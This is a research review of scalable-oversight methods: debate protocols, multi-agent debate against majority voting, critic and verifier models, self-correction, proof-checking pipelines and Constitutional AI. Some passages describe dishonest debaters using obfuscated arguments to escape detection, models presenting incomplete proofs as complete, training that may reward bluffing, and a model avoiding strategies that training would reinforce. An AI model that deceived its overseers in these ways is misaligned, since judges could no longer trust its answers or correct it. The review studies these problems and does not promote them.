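Theorists have meanwhile tried to relax the assumption that debaters are perfect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that suitable protocols give the debater with the right answer a higher expected payoff even if that debater has limited computing time. A remaining difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computation available. In the contract dispute, a debater might support "no fee applies" with 300 claims, each covering ten pages of the contract, where one claim is false. An honest opponent who suspects an error but cannot locate it has no specific claim to challenge, so the dishonest debater gets a draw.

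In 2025, the same three researchers published prover–estimator debate, a protocol meant to prevent this. As Buhl and colleagues outline it, one model (the prover) breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) gives each claim a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt about a set of claims without knowing which one is false. The rewards are meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

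The protocol relies on a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The 300 claims would violate it. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 300 are true is only 5%, but at 99.9% each it is 74%. Few estimators could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, yet the manager's decision depends on the difference. In such cases the protocol gives no answer, which avoids a false one but doesn't help the manager decide.

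Buhl and colleagues use this protocol to sketch how a developer could argue that an AI research assistant is safe. The argument depends on how training changes the model. If training brings both debaters close to their best possible strategies, they reason, the trained model should give bad answers in only a small share of cases. They list conditions that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, including that the model does not avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce. They do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible today.

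### Why multi-agent debate seemed to work

Multi-agent debate is designed to improve answers directly. In Yilun Du and colleagues' 2023 version, copies of one model answer separately, then revise their answers in one or more rounds, and a vote determines the final answer. Du and colleagues reported significant gains over a single answer in arithmetic, factual questions and writing short biographies.

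A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine responses, but it was compared with a single response, which uses less compute. Other researchers soon pointed out this mismatch. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li offered an explanation that models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In their model, exchanging messages can move a particular group towards or away from the right answer, but on average it doesn't make the agents more likely to be right, so the improvement over a single answer comes from the vote.

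In a toy example, three agents each independently have a 60% chance of being right, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each agent then reads all three answers and adopts one at random, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but their answers become more alike, and a second vote is right only 61.1% of the time. If each agent instead always adopted the majority answer, each would be right 64.8% of the time, the same as the first vote. For the exchange to improve on that vote, agents must be more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse, by more than following the majority would explain.

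### Debate against nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using their 23 small models from eleven developers. Each debate had three agents and three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. They used 100 questions per task.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
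| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the last three tasks. It scored 2.3 points lower than nine votes on CommonsenseQA, and the differences between the two methods on the other tasks were too small to distinguish from chance. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents read one another's responses in every round. It also took 1.6 times as long.

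On a fifth task, writing biographies of computer scientists, 55.6% of the checkable claims were accurate with debate, 54.6% with a single attempt, and 64.6% with nine separate attempts. The last figure is harder to interpret because the researchers pooled the nine biographies instead of choosing one.

The transcripts do not fit Choi's model perfectly. Agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so the exchange helped somewhat. In ten teams the researchers followed round by round, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, then stayed level through the fifth. Debate therefore improved on a vote over the agents' first answers, but it required more responses, and generating the same number of separate answers worked at least as well.

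Ferreira and colleagues expected debate to work better among agents that think differently, so they gave agents contrasting personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. This lowered average accuracy on the four tasks in the table from 84.4% to 81.9%. Teams of three nearly identical personalities did even worse, which suggests that playing any role made these models less accurate. Varying the randomness of the agents' answers made no difference.

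The researchers also found an error that may affect other studies. A debate transcript grows with each round, and for five models that reason at length, it filled the space the model had for reading and writing. Those models returned empty final answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In one comparison, debate at first trailed voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with more space, the difference was 0.06 points.

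### Reading leaves less room for thinking

That limited space is the subject of Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*. They consider agents that have a fixed window of tokens for everything they read and write. The room an agent has left for its own reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m,

where W is the window, q the length of the question, c a fixed overhead, n the number of agents and m the length of one agent's message. With a window of 1,200 tokens, a question and overhead of 100 each and messages of 200, an agent in a group of five has 200 tokens left for reasoning. An agent that only votes has 1,000.

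Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four reasoning tests, varying the window and the group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 settings. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Each comparison used the same window and group size for both methods, and the debates included a round of revision, which if anything should have favored debate.

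Voting's lead depended heavily on the window. At 1,200 tokens, voting was ahead by 42 points, or by 13.7 excluding settings where debaters had almost no room to write. By 6,000 tokens the lead had fallen below one point, and for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K it remained indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000. The 93% therefore partly reflects how many small windows the researchers chose to test. With plenty of space, the two methods performed about equally well, as they did for Ferreira and colleagues.

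On this account, debate would win if agents gained more accuracy from reading each other's messages than they lost from having less room to reason. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of reading the messages while holding the room for reasoning constant. Across four combinations of model and test, the effect was small and sometimes negative.

Reading other agents' answers helps so little partly because small models tend to adopt the most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested models with seven or eight billion parameters on hard mathematics and science questions. They compared ten copies of a model debating with ten copies that each revised their answers alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for equal or lower accuracy. Agents adopted the group's most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%, and other agents' reasoning disrupted correct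 answers at rates of up to 70%. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others.

By contrast, newer models mostly keep their original answers when they debate questions of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. In more than 90% of comparisons, a model ended the debate with the option it had started with. How much the models said they agreed depended mostly on their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in 10–19% when told to test each other's positions. Qian did not measure whether any answer improved, and models have less reason to change their answer to an opinion question than to a mathematics problem. Still, an overseer reading such a transcript can't assume from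 a lively argument that any model reconsidered its position.

### When debate does better than a vote

Debate is most likely to make models more accurate when the agents' messages contain something that another sample from the same model would not. The judged experiments fit this pattern, since judges gained most on tasks where the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen.

Teams of different models should meet this condition, since one model may have information that another lacks. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and found that they corrected each other more often than teams of identical models did. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for identical teams. But a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models was right 89.4% of the time, while the debates were right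 88.4% of the time. In larger teams, with five agents drawn from four models, the two methods were about even. Debate was significantly better in only one arrangement, teams with two copies of their weakest member, where it led by 2.8 points on MMLU. So most of the benefit of mixing models is available without discussion. Some weak and middling teams beat their own best member by ten points or more, and voting achieved this more often than debate did.

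Disagreement among the first answers may also help identify questions worth debating. Hu and colleagues compared a two-agent debate with a vote among three answers, allowing each method at most 960 generated tokens. On MuSiQue, the test that requires combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, while Ministral 3 8B scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting. On questions where all three answers in the vote differed, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35% for Llama and from 19% to 25% for Ministral. On the remaining questions, it slightly lowered accuracy.

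The comparison behind these gains did not really match compute, because debates typically used 422 to 518 tokens of the allowance and votes used 26 to 117. Disagreement among the votes is also a poor guide to where debate is needed. On 31 of the 47 questions where debate corrected Llama's vote, at least two of the three votes had agreed. An overseer who reserved debate for questions on which all three votes differed would miss those 31, including the ones where all three had agreed on a wrong answer.

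In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to fix shared mistakes by giving the agents a memory. The agents first debated hundreds of practice questions, and the system stored each debate with the right answer. During the test, each agent retrieved similar past debates. The system also used these debates to estimate how reliable the other agents were, and labelled their messages as high or low confidence. With three agents and three rounds, this method was more accurate on average than a vote among nine answers for all three main models.

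| Model | Nine votes | Plain debate | Debate with memory and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |

For the first two models, the gains over voting are modest, and the memory contained answers that the voters never received. Jin and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the same memory to a single agent, which did worse than the full system on average. But that agent answered only once, and a vote over nine of its answers would have been a fairer test.

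The result for Qwen3-8B is more surprising, because plain debate beat nine votes by 6.5 points without any memory. Most of that gain came from two subjects. Debate scored 82.1% to voting's 67.1% on the hardest competition problems, and 63.4% to 53.5% on engineering questions. The length limit may explain this. Each response could have up to 6,144 tokens, and Qwen3-8B can reason at great length, so some of its answers may have been cut off. In debate, an agent can read a peer's finished solution and then complete its own answer, but voting gives it no second attempt. The limit also applied only to what an agent wrote, whereas in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, every token an agent read left it one fewer to write with. Nguyen and colleagues mention another 2026 study that also found debate ahead when each agent had its own context window.

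If this explanation is right, debate helped by letting the model reason at greater length, and a vote over longer answers might work just as well. Jin and colleagues did not test that. In their data, Qwen3-8B recovered unusually often on the competition problems where most agents started out wrong. Even without the confidence labels, its agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one 52% of the time, compared with about 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

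Safety is the other area where debate has done well. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had groups of three small models debate how to respond to harmful requests, and measured the share of responses that were unsafe. When the models in one group each answered once, alone, 44.4% of their responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, were unsafe. The share fell to 37.0% when each model revised its own response, and to 28.9% when the models debated and another model asked probing questions.

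More samples could not explain that improvement. When each model gave five separate responses, 42.7% of them were unsafe on average, as expected, because drawing more samples does not change the average. A perfect selector, which picks a safe response whenever at least one of the five is safe, is a better comparison. It would still have failed on 29.7% of requests, so the debate did about as well as perfect selection. One sound objection may be enough to turn an unsafe response into a refusal, whereas a mathematics problem still has to be solved after someone notices an error.

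Asad and colleagues also compared debate with self-critique, in which a model revises its response according to rules written by people. Even with enough extra revisions to use about as many output tokens as a three-round debate, self-critique produced more unsafe responses. But much of debate's lead seems to come from memory. A separate model checked the responses, and the system stored lessons from the unsafe ones for later debates. Without those lessons, the same group of debating models produced far more unsafe responses than self-critique on HarmBench, 28.9% against 8.3%. With the lessons both in the prompt and trained into the models, debate's rate fell to 2.3%. On CoSafe, which spreads harmful requests over a conversation, debate did better even without memory, with 5.8% unsafe responses against 11.2% for self-critique. Memory barely changed accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, so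 these models became safer without becoming noticeably more capable.

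## When does criticism improve the answer?

Agents in a debate mostly read answers much like their own, whereas a critic looks only for faults. People judging AI work with a critic's help found faults they would otherwise have missed. Improving the work was harder, because a model that revises its own answers can also make correct ones wrong. The systems that later succeeded relied on separate, repeated checks.

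### Critics that help people find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms written by the model. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more faults.

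A reviewer who sees ecriticisms in a longer list may accept some bad ones, so a longer list is not necessarily better. To test for this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a planted flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the additional criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Help improved the reviewers' judging, but the task was easy and took people ten minutes at most.

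Two years later, OpenAI tried a harder task, finding errors in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to do this. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing one bug that a good critique should mention. The team used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. When contractors had no known bug to look for, they often disagreed about which critique was better.

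CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each review. When ChatGPT had introduced the bugs itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's training in critique would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it on inserted bugs. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to finding bugs, not to writing code.

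CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, reporting bugs that didn't exist or flagging trivial problems. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. When contractors edited or deleted CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a contractor checked, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT choosing which answers to recheck, but that choice is useful too.

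Critics did not significantly help in one experiment, where contractors had twenty minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics had too little computation. They had sampled many solutions to find one that worked, but took only one critique of each.

They distinguish helping human judges, which is their aim, from making the base model more capable. They expected that training on better judgements would produce better models, but they did not train any models to test this.

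### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

A critic is little help to the manager if it can detect that "no fee applies" is probably wrong but can't point to schedule 9. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between detecting a fault and pointing it out by comparing two ways of choosing between two summaries written by a model. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a fault. In the other, the model criticized each summary, and a person judged how serious the criticism was. If the first way picks better summaries, the model can detect some faults that its criticisms don't convey.

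The first way picked better summaries, and its lead did not shrink in larger models. The same was true for a logic puzzle, but the criticisms worked better for addition and reading comprehension. Some of the unspoken knowledge may be impossible to express as a useful criticism. For example, a model might recognise a careless writer's style without having noticed any particular mistake.

Saunders and colleagues also had models rewrite their summaries in response to their own criticisms. Only the large models improved their summaries this way. But generating several criticisms and using the best one worked only about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated highest, and the two methods took roughly the same computation. Rewriting the summary eight times without criticism and keeping the best version seemed to work better than either method. So these critics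 clearly helped people judge summaries, but they didn't clearly improve the model's own summaries more than other methods that used similar computation.

### What a verifier adds

A system can also filter its answers with a verifier instead of rewriting them. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's attempts are right, and that the verifier accepts right attempts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Then pt of all attempts are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so

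P(accepted answer is right) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On hard problems, it matters most that the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and the verifier accepts 90 of them. If it also accepts 10% of the 900 wrong attempts, that adds 90 wrong answers, and only 50% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 1% of the wrong attempts, that adds only nine, and 91% of the accepted answers are right. Accepting every right answer, while still accepting 10% of the wrong ones, would only raise that share from 50% to 53%.

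A good verifier can therefore pick out a right answer that is too rare to win a vote.

The formula assumes that t and f are the same for every attempt. In practice, a verifier will probably make most of its mistakes on the wrong answers that look most convincing. A system that retries until an answer passes will favor those answers.

Filtering also can't find a correct answer when the model never produces one. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred wrong attempts. The best the verifier can do is reject every attempt, so that the system gives no answer.

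Checking each attempt several times can greatly reduce the share of wrong attempts that are accepted. If five independent checks each accept 10% of wrong attempts and 90% of right ones, and all five must agree, the system accepts only one in 100,000 wrong attempts and still accepts 59% of the right ones. But the extra checks don't help if the same misleading step causes all five to accept a wrong attempt.

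### Why self-correction made answers worse

The simplest system of this kind uses one model as author, critic and reviser. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also found debate no better than voting, tested this setup. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the true answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

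| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction because they used a setup in which the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Another reported gain, from 53.0% to 61.1% on a constrained writing task, came from a first prompt that left out some of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

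The arithmetic of revision makes this harder for good models. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − as.

A model that is right 95% of the time and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones loses 1.9 points of accuracy. To break even, it must correct 38% of its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not do this because they could not reliably identify which of their answers were wrong.

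Newer models do better, mainly on tasks where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and made no right answer wrong.

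On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, revision raised the same model's accuracy only from 11.0% to 13.5%. The model corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it lost more than three quarters of its original right answers. Most of those were probably guesses that it replaced with other guesses. On another benchmark, revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

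Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a process that used two or three model calls, but they did not test a vote among several answers, so some of these gains may come from the additional computation. The strongest models gained least, perhaps because they had few errors left on some tests or because they already revise while reasoning. More specific feedback also seems to help. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made better corrections when told where their errors were.

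### Checking and revising in a loop

Mathematical proofs are a good test for such systems, because a model may find a proof easier to check than to write. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built theirs around existing models for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. It has six steps:

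1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour and to admit when it has only a partial result.
2. The model reviews this solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's instructions, checks every step. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete.
4. The model can then go through the list and remove mistaken complaints. (This step is optional.)
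5. The model revises the solution in response to the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults keep appearing.

The whole procedure runs several times because one run may fail. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. In an earlier test by MathArena, an independent evaluation project, each model wrote 32 solutions and picked its best, and the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Huang and Yang report a result of about 85.7%, which matches 36 of the 42 available points but not five of six problems (83.3%).

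The comparison doesn't control for compute, so it can't show how much of the gain came from criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always reached that limit in step 1. Step 2 gave it another 32,768 tokens, and Huang and Yang saw solutions improve noticeably in this step, before any verifier had checked them. The extra reasoning probably explains part of the gain, as it may have in debates between copies of Qwen3-8B.

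MathArena later ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The system scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone. This confirms a large gain, but the comparison again did not match compute. Huang and Yang say that their verifier rarely missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did. The system failed on the olympiad's sixth problem with all three models.

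*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics research system from Google DeepMind that uses the same Gemini model to generate, verify and revise solutions. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The researchers had noticed that the model could recognise flaws in its own solution once they separated the finished text from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that the model may otherwise miss these flaws because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported, or because training rewards bluffing.

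Aletheia, using no tools, scored 93% on 30 olympiad-style problems. It beat Deep Think, a Google system that explores many ideas in parallel, even when Deep Think used the same base model and more computation. Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation exactly, but this is still good evidence that Aletheia gains more at run time than extra computation alone would give.

The researchers also gave Deep Think 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computation. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the problems based on Aletheia's success, and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

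Aletheia often returns no solution, which makes the answers it does give more reliable. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right.

Its reliability was much lower on harder problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an earlier version on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős had intended. The others relied on a different interpretation, which often made the problem trivial. A verifier that uses the same interpretation will find nothing wrong with the proof.

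The filtering formula helps explain why so many wrong proofs passed. If the system produced a correct proof for 70 of the 700 problems and the verifier accepted 63 of those (90%), it would have passed 137 wrong proofs by accepting only about 22% of the other 630. On easier problems, where most attempts are correct, a much larger share of the proofs accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

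### Models that check better than they solve

In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems that they had solved but not yet published. Aletheia ran once with each of two base models and returned solutions to the same six problems both times. Most of the experts consulted judged four solutions correct in one run and five in the other. Each of the six problems had a correct solution in at least one run.

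Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, three other participants who worked with models by hand, report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that models repeatedly presented proofs as complete when they had gaps. But when they asked one model for a ruthless audit of another's proof, it found real errors, even on problems that the auditing model could not solve. Oversight researchers hope for this pattern, but the finding is only an impression, because the three did not count how many errors the audits missed.

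*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a model on 21 proofs from the same challenge that experts had clearly judged valid or invalid. When the model checked each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous style, on topics the model didn't know well. Sun then required the model to expand every step and justify every outside theorem the proof relied on. The model caught all ten invalid proofs this way, but failed to confirm three of the eleven valid ones because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated.

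Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the stricter method is good enough. A verifier that accepts 10% of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 35% of the time, and on a hard problem, whether most accepted proofs are right can depend on whether the verifier accepts 10% of invalid proofs or 1%.

The newest models can still miss errors that a well-designed checking procedure finds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an error in a number theory manuscript that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the newer GPT-6 Astra had missed over twelve rounds of review. Liu worked on these systems and selected the examples, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

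### How strict a verifier should be

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one more than a gold medal required, and measures how often the system's verifiers were wrong. The system uses the public release of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model and two specially trained versions, one trained further on examples of proofs and checks and the other by reinforcement learning. It first writes 384 proofs of each problem. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. If none passes, the models revise the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to eight rounds in all.

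The researchers tested the verifiers on 300 proofs from practice problems, and a jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct. The last column below gives the filtering formula's result for a problem the model solves in 10% of its attempts.

| Verifier | Accepts right proofs | Accepts wrong proofs | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, 8 of 8 judgements | 77.2% | 31.6% | 21% |
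| Example-trained version, 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 65% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 21% |

The strictest rule rejects more than four in five correct proofs, but it is still the best choice here. A wrongly rejected proof usually stays among the candidates for revision, so the mistake delays the search, while wrongly accepting a proof ends it. These 300 proofs included an unusually large share of convincing ones, so the verifiers would probably accept fewer ordinary wrong attempts. The 1.1% is uncertain because it rests on just two proofs.

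Requiring these models to agree would not have caught the flaws in those two proofs, because all three versions gave both proofs full marks in every judgement. One of the proofs had only a minor flaw. In the contest, the system's own verifiers and the outside jury both put its score at about 32 points, while the official score was 30. The difference came from two problems on which the models gave credit to proofs that human graders awarded one point out of seven. Models from four companies made the same kind of mistake, so using another company's model as the verifier may not remove it.

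### Choosing without revising

If a good verifier is what matters, a system should do well by choosing among its attempts without revising them. Nous Research's *Nomos* works this way. Up to 32 workers write proofs in parallel, and the model scores each proof out of seven. The system stops when every problem has four proofs with full marks or time is nearly up. It then groups the proofs by conclusion and keeps the group the model considers correct, even if it is not the largest. Finally, the model compares the remaining proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament. Nomos scored 87 of 120 points on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate contest.

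Nomos shows that a system can score well without revising its answers based on feedback, but not how much selection added. The system uses Nous Research's *nomos-1*, a version of Qwen3-30B trained in proof-writing. The ordinary Qwen3-30B scored 24 points in the same system, so the 63-point difference came from training. That training may have led to more correct proofs, better scoring of proofs, or both. To measure how much selection added, Nous Research would need to compare these scores with those of nomos-1 on its own.

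Revision can turn a wrong attempt into a right one, which selection can't do. NVIDIA's experiments suggest that this matters. On 30 practice problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning wrote 128 proofs for each problem and had one accepted for seven problems. After one round of 128 revisions, that number rose to 12, and the outside jury's total score for the accepted proofs rose from 47 to 82 points. In a separate test, doubling the number of first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof only from 13 to 14, and the score from 87 to 92. That test used a looser rule for accepting proofs, which left fewer problems to gain, but the difference between the two improvements is still large.

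Adding attempts from a second model also helped. Moshkov and colleagues added 64 attempts per problem from the example-trained version, which took about as many tokens as doubling the first model's attempts. When the jury scored the top-ranked proof for all 30 problems, this combination earned 159 of 210 points, compared with 139 for the doubled attempts.

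## What happens when critics supply the training reward?

A system that uses a critic at run time has to repeat the extra checking for every question, and the model itself never improves. Training can make the gain last. If the developer rewards the model for answers that the critic accepts, the model's weights change, and it then gives better answers in one attempt without the critic. Anyone who has the new weights has the improvement, and can add a critic again to gain more.

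A common training method works on groups of answers. The model writes, say, eight answers to a practice question, and each earns a reward r. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the critic accepts two of the eight answers, those two have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A run-time filter needs a right answer to the question at hand, but training needs right answers to only some of the practice questions, as long as what the model learns from them carries over to others.

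Training on a critic's judgments also makes the critic's mistakes last. A wrongly accepted answer at run time spoils only that result, but a training reward that keeps favoring the same mistake teaches the model to make it.

### Criticism in place of human labels

Anthropic used criticism this way to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without having people label harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the reply a wise, ethical and polite person would give, and had models apply them in two stages.

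In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each reply four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a new model to give the revised replies directly. In the second stage, that model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one. These choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, trained a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The written critiques were used to revise replies in the first stage, not to calculate the reward.

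Human evaluators found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels of harm. Part of that difference may come from a change in the instructions. Labellers of the older training data often favored evasive replies, while the new graders were told to prefer replies that explained a refusal.

The critiques added little in large models. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked for a revision directly, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually an improvement. The researchers kept the critiques partly because doing so might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

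This was a lasting change in behavior, and it needed far fewer human labels. But the experiment did not test whether the model had become better at difficult tasks, and when the revisions were scored on helpfulness alone, their scores fell with each round.

### Rewarding each step of a solution

Mathematics offers a clearer test of capability. Developers usually use outcome supervision, which rewards a solution if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is bad. Process supervision gives feedback on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4.

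People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model learned to predict these labels and scored each new solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 82%. If one step drops to 30%, the score falls to 25%.

The researchers then used each reward model to choose among 100 solutions to each question on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training.

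| Exam | Questions | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome-supervised model did worse than majority voting on three of the four exams, and its small overall lead came from the contest problems. The process-supervised model did best on all four. It also picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time on 500 competition problems, where it had many more solutions to choose from.

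The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on smaller models, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better. They attribute this to the amount of information in each label. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so marking a solution wrong adds little information, and identifying the wrong step adds much more. An earlier study by other researchers had found no difference in final accuracy on grade-school problems, perhaps because it used much less step-by-step feedback.

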